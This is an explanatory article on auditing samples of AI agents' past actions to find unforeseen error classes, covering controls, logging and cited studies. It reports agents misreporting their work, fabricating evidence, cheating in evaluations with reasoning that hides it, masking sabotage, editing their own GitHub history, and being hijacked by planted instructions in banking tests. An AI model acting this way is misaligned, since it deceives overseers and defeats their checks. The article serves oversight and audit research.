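# Auditing samples of AI agents' past actions to find kinds of error that existing controls miss

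## What is a post-hoc audit of sampled agent actions?

In a post-hoc audit of sampled agent actions, an organisation takes a sample of its AI agents' past actions and has people or other AI systems read the records closely to find kinds of error that nobody had listed. "Post-hoc" means that the reading happens after the actions have taken effect, so the audit cannot stop the actions it examines. The organisation can use the findings to change the safeguards on later actions.

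Organisations need such a review because most safeguards cover only failures that someone predicted, such as an agent deleting the wrong database. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) make this point about building limits around an agent in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. They also report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. An unforeseen failure is now more likely to affect something outside the conversation than to produce only bad text.

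### Agents, actions, sessions and traces

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a payment interface. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a cycle in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In its example, an agent processes receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, picking out the amount and vendor, assigning a category and filing the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

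An action is any step in which an agent affects or queries something outside itself, usually through a tool call. A session is all the actions an agent takes on one task, from the request to the final report. A trace is the stored record of a session. Other writers call it a log or transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls, the tools' outputs, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

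### The controls an action meets

A control is any standing measure that prevents or flags an error. An action typically meets controls in this order:

1. Permissions fix which tools, files and accounts the agent can reach at all. An agent without credentials for the payroll system cannot alter payroll, whatever it attempts.
2. Rules test each call against a fixed condition, such as a ban on deleting a certain folder or a ceiling on payments.
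3. Approval steps hold an action until a person agrees to it.
4. A real-time classifier, usually a second AI model, assesses the action just before it runs and allows or blocks it.
5. Later monitors go through the trace once the action or the session is over, and raise an alert when something matches their instructions.

A UT Austin course distinguishes permission, which is what an agent can touch, from approval, which is when it must ask. Accountants divide controls by timing. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, separates preventive controls, which keep errors from occurring, from detective controls, which find errors that have occurred. Of the controls listed above, only the later monitor is detective. OpenAI runs one over its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised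 about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests by staff. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. That comparison includes only errors that employees notice, so it would not reveal errors that they don't look for and the monitor isn't designed to detect.

Real systems rarely send every action past every control. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude, lists six steps for checking an action: custom checks called hooks, rules that deny, rules that ask, the session's permission mode, rules that allow, and finally a callback, a function the organisation can write to make its own decision. An action approved at an earlier step never reaches the callback, so any checks placed there are skipped without warning.

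Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces the human approver. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools on a fixed list and edits inside the project folder are allowed automatically, and the classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands and web requests. An action that no control flagged may therefore have been examined by hardly any of them.

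### An invented example: the invoice agent

Here is an invented example that later sections also use. A company runs an agent that pays supplier invoices. In a week it completes 10,000 sessions averaging 20 actions each, or 200,000 actions in total. Three controls apply: a limit on the size of each payment, an approval step for suppliers the company has not paid before, and a classifier that checks each payment call separately for signs of fraud.

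Occasionally a payment call times out because the agent's software gets no answer from the bank, although the bank may have made the payment anyway. Sometimes the agent checks the account before doing anything else, and sometimes it pays again. Each payment is within the limit, the supplier is familiar and neither payment looks fraudulent, so the existing controls raise no alert.

The company pays the same invoice twice in 10 sessions a week, or one session in 1,000. If only the second payment counts as an error, that is one action in 20,000. This adds up to 520 double payments a year.

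### Caught errors, missed errors and coverage gaps

Existing controls stop some errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

Other errors get past a control meant to stop them. Anthropic tested the same classifier on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

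Human approvers can miss far more than the classifier does. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer at work. Even so, human approval is a weak control when it depends on someone reading a prompt carefully after dozens of others.

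A coverage gap is a class of error that no existing control was designed to catch. In the invoice example, the payment limit, the approval step and the classifier all worked, but the company still paid twice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a real coverage gap in a personal-assistant system. A logging bug put an error page into the text that the system supplied to its language model. No detector fired and no test failed when the model wrote the page up as an industry analysis of a "platform crisis" and sent it to the user as a routine digest.

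What to repair depends on whether an error is a miss or a coverage gap. The PCAOB makes nearly the same distinction for controls over financial reporting. A deficiency in operation exists when a properly designed control does not work as designed. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when an existing control would not meet its objective even if it worked as designed. For an agent, an error is a miss if at least one existing control would have stopped it by working exactly as specified, and a coverage gap if none would have. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest a similar test, in which a developer can count a failure as unseen if the fixes already in place for earlier failures would not address it.

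A classifier's instructions can be so broad that it is hard to distinguish a miss from a coverage gap. Suppose the invoice company had told its classifier to block any payment the company would not want. Every double payment would then technically count as a miss. But the classifier examines one call at a time and has no information about the earlier payment, so rewording its instructions would not help. Treating the error as a coverage gap leads to the right repair. The accounting parallel is also limited here, because an accountant starts from a stated control objective and checks whether the controls meet it. A coverage gap often has no stated objective behind it because nobody had thought of one.

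### Four reasons to read the same traces

Looking for coverage gaps is one of several reasons to read agent traces. Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to decide on their purpose first. The purpose determines which traces to pull.

| Purpose | Question in the invoice example | What to draw |
|---|---|---|
| Control check | Did a person approve every payment to a new supplier? | Payments to new suppliers |
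| Prevalence estimate | In what share of sessions does the agent pay twice? | Random sessions from the whole week |
| Incident investigation | Why did this supplier receive two payments on Tuesday? | Every record that bears on those payments |
| Discovery audit | What is going wrong that nobody has listed? | Sessions from the whole week, including those that every control passed |

To check a control, an auditor needs occasions on which the control should have acted, so sessions with familiar suppliers provide no evidence about the approval step. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. (If the true rate were 5%, 60 random items would all be free of failures about one time in twenty.) The auditor has to test the control itself, because the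 PCAOB does not allow anyone to infer that a control works from an absence of errors in the accounts. Accounts can also contain errors when a control works. The double payments would still be there even if all 60 sampled approvals were correct.

Anthropic's evaluation of its classifier was a control check that used a separate sample for each of the two ways a classifier can fail. The company used 10,000 ordinary tool calls to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, which was 0.4% of the time. It used the 52 overreaching actions to measure how often the classifier misses dangerous ones. Someone had already noticed the problem in each of those 52, either an employee who refused the action or a reviewer who flagged it later. The company can therefore use this sample to measure how often the classifier misses familiar kinds of error, but not to discover unfamiliar kinds.

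To estimate an error's prevalence, the share of sessions or actions that contain it, a reviewer needs a fixed definition of the error and a random sample of everything the agents did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from customers' traffic. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The company acknowledges that sampling single calls gives extra weight to agents that make many of them and cannot show how actions combine. Reviewing single calls would miss the error in the invoice example, because each payment looks correct until it is compared with the other.

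An incident investigation examines a known event, so it involves no random sampling. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The investigators want to know what happened, whether it broke policy, and who or what was responsible. They need every record connected with that email, including any earlier attempt that a policy check blocked.

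Wu's protocol for such cases requires the operator, before fixing anything, to trace the causal chain, rebuild the timeline and identify what triggered the failure, what spread it and what hid it. An investigation this detailed explains one event well, but it cannot show how often such failures happen. It also begins only after somebody notices a problem, so, as Wu acknowledges, the collection omits failures that nobody has noticed yet.

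A discovery audit has to include sessions that nobody complained about and no control flagged, because coverage gaps show up only there. Every session needs some chance of selection, though not necessarily an equal one. Readers need whole sessions and an open question instead of a checklist. Accounting gives only partial guidance here, because the sampling rules in *AS 2315* do not apply when an auditor looks at a few transactions just to understand how a business operates, and the early stages of a discovery audit are close to that. Li and colleagues propose a more suitable quantity to estimate, the probability that the next session contains a failure unlike any found so far.

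One sample can sometimes serve two purposes. The PCAOB lets auditors use the same items to test a control and to look for errors in the accounts, provided that they use the larger of the two sample sizes and evaluate the results separately. By the same logic, a random sample of sessions drawn to find new kinds of error can also be used to estimate how common known kinds are. Sessions chosen because customers complained about them can't be used for this estimate, because they aren't a random sample.

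### The audit loop

A discovery audit runs in five steps, shown here with the invoice agent.

1. **Record.** The company stores a trace of each session. The trace has to show the timeout and both payment calls, which nobody should take for granted: Nian and colleagues note that current tools rarely represent retries as identifiable phases.
2. **Sample.** The auditors draw sessions from the sampling frame, here the list of the week's 10,000 sessions. They cannot find what is not on that list. This matters because Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to save money by logging less than everything, and each saving of that sort takes something out of the auditors' reach.
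3. **Read.** A reviewer goes through each chosen session from the request to the final report. The reviewer may be a person or a scanner, meaning a fixed program or a language model with instructions. In one session the reviewer notices two payments for one invoice, 40 seconds apart.
4. **Classify.** The reviewer works out what mechanism produced the error. "Paid an invoice twice" describes an event. "Repeated an action with outside effects after a timeout, without checking whether the first attempt had worked" describes an error class, and it would also take in duplicate orders and duplicate emails.
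5. **Change the controls.** The company adds a measure against the whole class. It might attach a unique reference to each intended payment, for instance, so that the bank ignores a repeat.

From then on, a double payment is a known error, and an ordinary control check can measure how often the controls miss one. The auditors sample the next week's sessions and go back to looking for kinds of error that aren't yet on the list.

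## Why do new kinds of error get past existing controls?

Engineers write controls for errors that have happened or that they have imagined, so each control covers one error and others like it. More checks of the same kind make a known error less likely to recur but don't catch kinds nobody has thought of. The invoice company, for example, could add a hundred tests of its payment limit, and all of them would pass while the agent kept paying some invoices twice.

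Errors that come from several parts acting together are especially hard to foresee. In the invoice example, a slow reply from the bank is harmless by itself, and so is an agent that retries a failed call. Wu, who documented the fabricated "platform crisis", also found that every part involved in that system's failures was simple and correct by itself, and that the failures came from combinations. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 40 scheduled jobs has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, and engineers test only the ones they think of.

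Tests can also contain the same mistaken assumption as the code they check. One function in Wu's system looked for a file in three places, but on the live machine the file was in none of them. The developers had arranged their test files according to the same assumption, so the tests passed while the function ran in a fallback mode for five days.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu's system is a personal assistant that runs on one Mac and exchanges messages with its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly synthesis of saved notes, and uses language models from eight providers. By June 2026, its controls included 4,286 unit tests, which each check one small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which are fixed rules for how the system should be set up and behave.

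Wu collected every failure between April 9 and June 2, 2026 that reached the live system, continued for a time while all the automatic indicators stayed green, and ended in a full written investigation. There were 22, which Wu grouped by mechanism:

- In eight, someone had skipped a step in setting up a job, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked.
- In five, a layer of software discarded an error or removed the information about its cause.
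- In four, the code relied on an assumption about its surroundings that was false.
- In four, the system turned a failure or unlabelled material into plausible false content.
- In one, the operating system behaved in an unexpected way.

People found roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's messages and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. The owner began setting aside 30 minutes a week for this reading, with no coding allowed, and people kept finding more this way than the automatic checks did.

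Unit tests found almost none of the failures, but the study's design guarantees that result, because an error that a test catches never becomes a silent failure. The 70% figure is approximate and comes from one system, whose owner may be unusually attentive. It is good evidence that a reader can find errors that thousands of checks missed, but it doesn't measure how many errors those checks stopped.

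The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a file reserved by the software that runs the agent. Any text in that file makes the model answer with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needs attention, and another component removes the acknowledgement from outgoing messages. The user therefore got no replies, although every component was working as designed.

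In the 60-day case, macOS was blocking both the backups to an external drive and the tools that the investigators used to find out why. Those tools returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal.

Wu concludes that how long a failure goes unnoticed depends on how far it is from anything that observes it, not on how complicated the code is. The failures that went unnoticed longest may be missing from the data, since any that were still unnoticed in June could not be included.

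### What the fixed checks could have caught

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how the system's "audit" would have handled them. This audit was a daily run of the fixed governance checks, and nobody sampled or read traces for it, so the review tested existing controls rather than discovery audits.

| Result | Incidents, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The checks, as they stood beforehand, could have fully caught the failure | 0 |
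| The checks could have given a partial early warning | 2 |
| The failure lay in a dimension that no check had ever considered | 12 |
| Checks added afterwards block at least half of the same class | 13 |

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because Wu included an incident only if the automatic indicators had stayed green, which excluded any failure that the checks caught in full. The 12 incidents are more informative because the reason for the failures is known. They were coverage gaps, so running the existing checks more often or maintaining them better would not have helped.

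The 13 shows that fixed checks are valuable once an error is known. Wu tested new checks by reintroducing the fault and confirming that the alarm went off. This is strong evidence that a check catches the original fault, but weaker evidence that it catches other faults of the same class.

Wu and Claude made all these judgments, and no independent coder classified the incidents. Claude had also helped to build the system, investigate the incidents and write the paper. The investigations are public, so others can check them. The percentages describe one system over eight weeks and may not hold elsewhere.

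### How a failed step becomes a plausible report

When a step fails in conventional software, it often leaves an error code, a crash or a blank space. A language model that receives an error message as input may turn it into fluent prose that looks like a successful result. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The "platform crisis" developed as follows:

1. A nightly job used a language model to extract interesting signals from about 290 saved notes, and then used a model again to combine the signals into an analysis.
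2. Some text from the web contained a malformed character. The program that was writing a request to the model failed at that character, which left the request incomplete.
3. The component that passes requests to the models rejected the incomplete request and returned the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function wrote the error to the channel that carried the job's results. The next script saved everything on that channel, so it stored the error messages as if they were signals from the notes.
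5. The second model call had instructions to find connections between signals from different fields. The model received the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The crisis was invented and has no connection with the real break-in at Hugging Face that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) discussed in July. The most important repair was a single redirection operator that sent error messages to a separate channel. Noticing the problem was the hard part, because the digest arrived on time and read like any other.

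False content can also arise without an error message. Another of the assistant's jobs gave a model an unlabelled list of research papers as background. The model inferred that the user's own project had been released and announced the release in the evening digest. In a third case, a weekly review job lost its connection to the model, so a simple backup program sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had written it.

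An agent can also invent evidence for its own answer. Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026) describes an agent that helped people plan their conference schedules. Asked about famous speakers, it named Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and a nonexistent founder of Stability AI. Its only data tool returned conference tracks, not speakers. When the developer questioned the answer, the agent insisted that the names came from the official data. The trace listed a tool call, so a check that a tool had run would have missed the error. The developer wrote a check comparing names with the database only after reading the trace. Sentry sells software for monitoring agents, so it has an interest in recommending that developers read traces, but the error in this example is clear.

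### False reports in everyday coding work

Wu's four fabrications come from one unusual system. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, provide broader evidence from developers' ordinary work. From 500 random sessions in a public collection, they gathered 435 reports of work an agent said it had done, at most one per session. One researcher compared each report with the record of the session, and another verified the result. In 162 reports, or 37%, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

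Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the problem. In one, an agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the proposed change the user wanted updated was still the old version. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had examined the previous version. The tests and the health check gave correct results, but neither covered what the agent claimed.

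The 37% includes unsupported claims that may still be true, and many of the errors were probably minor. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and Yang and colleagues do not offer the figure as an estimate for the whole collection. Even so, their random sample could include false reports that the user believed. By contrast, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted only problems that developers objected to, in a larger set of sessions that includes the same collection. Misreported work appeared in 23% of those problems, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 even as problems became less frequent overall.

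More capable models still have this fault. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files small enough for the models to take in whole. In 68% of runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 80% of those runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. These were controlled tests, so the rates may differ in daily use.

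### Can broader controls catch unforeseen errors?

A control can catch an error without specifying the mechanism behind it. If the invoice company compared its paid invoices with its bank statement every day, it would find double payments whatever caused them.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers some evidence that when someone other than the agent can check the outcome, the agent's failures are less likely to end with a false claim of success. In simulated customer service for airlines and shops, where only the agent could act on the account, about 45% of failures ended that way. In simulated telecom support, where a simulated customer could also check the state of the system, the share was 3%. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

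Developers can also test a category of situations before launch. Sentry's developer recommends asking an agent questions that its data cannot answer, which would have exposed the invented speakers. Such controls miss fewer errors, but someone still has to decide which outcomes to compare or which situations to test. A bank reconciliation, for example, would not reveal that the agent had emailed a supplier's account details to the wrong person.

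Another option is to have an AI model look for anything suspicious. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that fixed rules cover few new kinds of failure, while AI monitors share the weaknesses of the agents they watch.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried combining the two on the same personal assistant. Five fixed rules, based on past incidents, scanned the assistant's messages and passed anything suspicious to a language model for judgment. The rules caught all six examples of known fabrications but none of the four examples of new kinds. Messages that trigger no rule normally never reach the model, so it could not catch what the rules missed. The test was tiny, but rules that describe past errors would be expected to miss new kinds.

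Wu labelled 24 incidents for this work, and 16 of them left no message text in which a reader could have found the fault. This seems to conflict with the finding that people discovered about 70% of failures by reading messages. Part of the explanation is that a person also notices when an expected message doesn't arrive, which a program that scans message text cannot do.

Adding controls introduces new failures. In Wu's system, 67 governance checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. A tool meant to keep the system's settings in order altered them and caused three incidents. Later reviews of the code found a log checker that returned "ok" when the whole log was missing, and a scan for leaked passwords that gave the same all-clear whether it had found nothing or failed to run.

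One such fault lasted about five months. Two jobs passed new material to a program that was supposed to save it as notes. In 327 cases, the program discarded the material, saved a meaningless fragment in its place and reported success. The fragments then entered the assistant's search index and its nightly syntheses. The owner discovered them while checking something else, when a count that should have been positive was zero.

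## What must be recorded for an audit to see an error?

An audit can find an error only if the records contain evidence of it. If the invoice company had stored only each session's final report, "Invoice paid", auditors could not have found the double payments from those reports. The company has to decide what to store before anyone knows which errors to look for.

### One action, one session, many sessions

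Some errors are visible in a single action. If an agent emails a password to a customer, a reader can see the mistake in the email call itself. But a reader needs the record of the whole session to see that an agent made the same payment twice.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. In two banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The payee's account number appears in the transaction history in the legitimate run, but only in the text of an email in the attacked run. A reader needs the outputs of the earlier calls to tell the two payments apart.

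Other errors are spread over several sessions. Suppose the invoice agent stops after the timeout, and the next morning, in a new session, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. Each session then contains one payment, so neither shows the duplicate by itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent in a July 2026 cyber test left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found and used them. An auditor needs the records of several runs to follow that sequence.

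| Where the error is visible | Invoice example | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A payment exceeds the limit | The tool's name and the full arguments |
| One session | The agent pays again after a timeout | Tool outputs, including errors, and the order and times of calls |
| Many sessions | A new session pays an invoice that an earlier one had paid | An identifier that links sessions, such as the invoice number |
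| Outside the trace | The agent reports a payment that the bank never made | The account's state before and after, or the bank's statement |

### Evidence that a list of tool calls leaves out

A tool call shows what the agent asked for, which may differ from what happened. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a two-way check between the log and the changes in the agent's surroundings. Every change must match an approved and executed action in the log, otherwise something bypassed the approval step. Every such action must also match a change, otherwise the log is false. The check only establishes what happened, so the double payments would pass it, because both are in the log and both reached the bank. A reader would still have to recognise the error.

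Records should show more than whether each action was approved. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times. It recommends storing an identifier for each approval and a count of how often the agent has used it.

When a long session outgrows what the model can take in, the agent's software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If a summary drops an instruction, an auditor reading the full transcript would think the agent ignored it, even though the model no longer had it. The trace must include what the model received at each step so that the auditor can check whether the instruction was still there.

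Intermediate files should be recorded for a similar reason. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on agents repairing security flaws, in which judges agreed least about where a repair first went wrong when the traces kept only the final file.

Shah and Kathrotia also tested how much automatic checks depend on what is recorded. They planted faults in 120 of 240 multi-step runs. Checks on a log of tool calls caught 16.7% of the faults, while checks on their fuller records, which also cover memory, summaries and restored states, caught 98.3%. They chose faults that the fuller records were designed to expose, so the gap could be much smaller for other errors.

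### Where the figure of 29.3% comes from

Shah and Kathrotia report that general safety rules flagged 29.3% of benign runs because the traces lacked approvals and timestamps. The figure comes from Kekatos and colleagues, who applied five rules to stored AgentDojo runs. Each rule requires an earlier approval for a risky type of action, such as moving money or deleting something. The rules flagged 36 of the 123 runs that contained no attack (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%) and 70.1% of the successful attacks.

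None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, whether or not it was harmful. In the banking tasks, which often require moving money, they flagged 79.2% of the benign runs.

The original study shows that better logging alone would not have fixed this. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start, and the agent then works alone, so nobody had a chance to approve anything. The missing timestamps probably didn't contribute to the 29.3% either, because the five rules depend only on whether an approval came earlier, which can be determined from the order of the calls. The missing timestamps did prevent testing rules with time limits, such as one that accepts a user's consent for only 24 hours.

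Using more of the context reduced false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule so that it flagged only payees who had not appeared in earlier account data. The rule then flagged 24% of benign banking runs, down from 44%, and caught 70% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. The benign percentages come from only 25 runs, but across 700 benign banking runs from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms.

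One proposal is to record twelve fields for each event in a trace: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after and trust domain (whether the content came from a trusted part of the system).

### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of auditability, each of which can fail while the others hold:

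- Action recoverability: the record has enough detail to reconstruct what the agent did. A payment call without its amount fails here.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes retries, approvals, fallbacks and handoffs between agents.
- Policy checkability: the record has the fields that someone needs to decide whether the agent followed a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: a reader can trace an action back through the tools and agents to the person who requested it.
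- Evidence integrity: a reader can tell whether anyone has altered the record.

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log holds. Suppose the invoice company logs the supplier and amount of each payment but not the invoice number. An auditor who sees two payments of $500 can't tell whether they are a double payment or two months' rent. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a separate verdict, alongside "comply" and "violate".

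Their framework starts from stated rules, whereas a discovery audit looks for errors that no rule covers. A company can't work out which fields it will need to detect an unknown error, so it is safer to store complete inputs and outputs than only the fields that current rules use.

### Auditing before, during and after a run

A finished trace contains more evidence than a plan or a half-finished run, but reviewers may still fail to use it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 automatic auditing methods, including eleven language models acting as judges. Some tasks gave the methods only an agent's configuration, some a growing part of its trace, and some the whole trace.

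| Stage | Question | Measure | Baseline | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Does the agent have permissions it doesn't need? | F1 | 0.601 | 0.020–0.695 |
| During | Will this coding run fail? | AUC | 0.483 | 0.534–0.818 |
| During | Will this customer-service run fail? | AUC | 0.498 | 0.541–0.645 |
| After | Did this coding run fail? | AUC | 0.483 | 0.319–0.850 |
| After | Did this customer-service run fail? | AUC | 0.498 | 0.490–0.665 |
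| After | Which step caused the failure? | Top-1 | 0.119 | 0.048–0.452 |

F1 combines the share of real problems a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Top-1 is the share of runs in which the method's first guess is the right step. The baseline flags everything in the permissions test and guesses at random in the other tests. Three further tests used planted faults, and Zhao and colleagues treat those only as diagnostics.

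The stages use different questions and measures, so the table doesn't show how much each extra piece of evidence helps. The permission scores also need careful interpretation, because in one of the six sources of configurations the permission that the task needed always came first, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 unneeded permissions without a mistake.

Even with complete traces, the best method found the faulty step in fewer than half of the failed runs. Zhao and colleagues point out that a low score can result from either too little evidence in the record or a weak method. One way to tell which is to add a piece of evidence and repeat the check, as Kekatos and colleagues did with the payee's history.

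### Is written reasoning enough?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer might hope to find errors there. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tested this for one kind of misconduct. The models had to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system, and AISI counted any prohibited or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. Each of the five models attempted to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its runs. A language model counted the attempts from the models' reasoning and actions, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds because that language model may have missed some cases.

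The models' reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI's text gives no overall rate, but The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports figures for two models. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it writes for each action, produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of unauthorised conduct in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it lacked full access to their reasoning. When AISI later asked the models about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

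An ordinary mistake may leave even less trace in the reasoning. The invoice agent could mistakenly write "the payment failed, trying again" because it didn't check whether the payment had gone through. A reader would need the bank's record to confirm the error.

Reasoning is still worth storing alongside the actions. In separate tests, AISI checked whether models reasoned about sabotage but presented their work as harmless. Among cases where a model continued sabotage it had already reasoned about, this mismatch appeared in 65% for Claude Mythos Preview and in 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. A reviewer who saw only the models' messages to users would have missed the mismatch.

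### Gaps in the sampling frame

Errors can also be missing because the logging software never recorded the action. Claude Code can run a small program, called a hook, after a tool call. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) reports that one hook runs only after successful calls and another runs after failed ones. The study's published logger used only the first, so it never recorded a failed command until the researchers corrected it.

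The same fault would hide the double payments. The first call, which timed out, would leave no entry, and the second would look like a single normal payment. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the first call is absent from every trace.

An empty result is just as ambiguous, as it was with the blocked diagnostic tools in Wu's system. A tool should return one result when it checked and found nothing, and a different one when it could not check. An auditor can test this by planting an item that the tool should find.

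Nian and colleagues describe the same problem in traces, where a missing approval step may mean that the approval never happened or that nobody logged it. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. The invoice company could also compare its traces with the bank's list of payments. A payment with no matching trace would show that the sampling frame is incomplete.

Evidence from another system can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for in the traces. In the GitHub incident, AISI's general security monitoring raised the first alert when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

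### Keeping records where the agent cannot alter them

An agent with access to files may be able to change its own logs, by accident or on purpose. In one incident, after someone publicly challenged an agent's proposed code change, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless.

Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend that the software around the model write the records, in a store that the agent cannot modify. HarnessAudit, a test system by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), similarly logs every tool call, resource access, message between agents and state change, and takes snapshots of the environment before and after each run. The agents can neither see nor manipulate these recording channels. Across 210 tasks, Liu and colleagues found that task completion was a poor guide to whether the agent had acted safely. Most violations involved access to resources or information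 passed between agents, and these can go unnoticed when the final answer is correct.

Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection against log tampering. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the log is append-only, which prevents deletion and reordering. The third adds a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so a later change breaks the chain. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

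These measures protect a record from later changes but don't make its contents true. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that made an attacker's account look like a known payee. Their check then accepted the payee in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. The trick never worked when the check trusted only replies to lookups the agent had made.

In *EnvOS* (2026), a study of auditing agents that operate computers, the original checks missed 7 of 15 deliberate corruptions of the records. A rebuilt set caught all 15, but it read the same archives, so it would still miss a fault that falsified every copy in the same way. For payments, the bank's statement is a copy that the agent's system doesn't control.

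### Storage and privacy

Basic records take little storage or time to make. At the 512 bytes per event that Shah and Kathrotia use for illustration, the invoice company's 200,000 weekly actions would take about 100 megabytes. Most of their recording steps added around 12 to 22 millionths of a second. Full documents and tool outputs take more space, and screenshots account for most of the storage. A thousand screenshots can take from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. If a screenshot wasn't saved and the page has since changed, an auditor can't recreate it.

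To save space, a log can store a fingerprint of each document, with the document itself kept elsewhere. A reviewer can use the fingerprint to check that a document hasn't changed, but needs the document itself to look for unfamiliar errors.

Privacy raises the same problem, since traces can contain customers' messages, account numbers and medical details. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed hashes (codes that only someone with a secret key can compute) and keeping full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. A reviewer could still tell from hashed account numbers that two payments went to the same account, but not that the agent had mistyped the number.

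### What the EU AI Act requires

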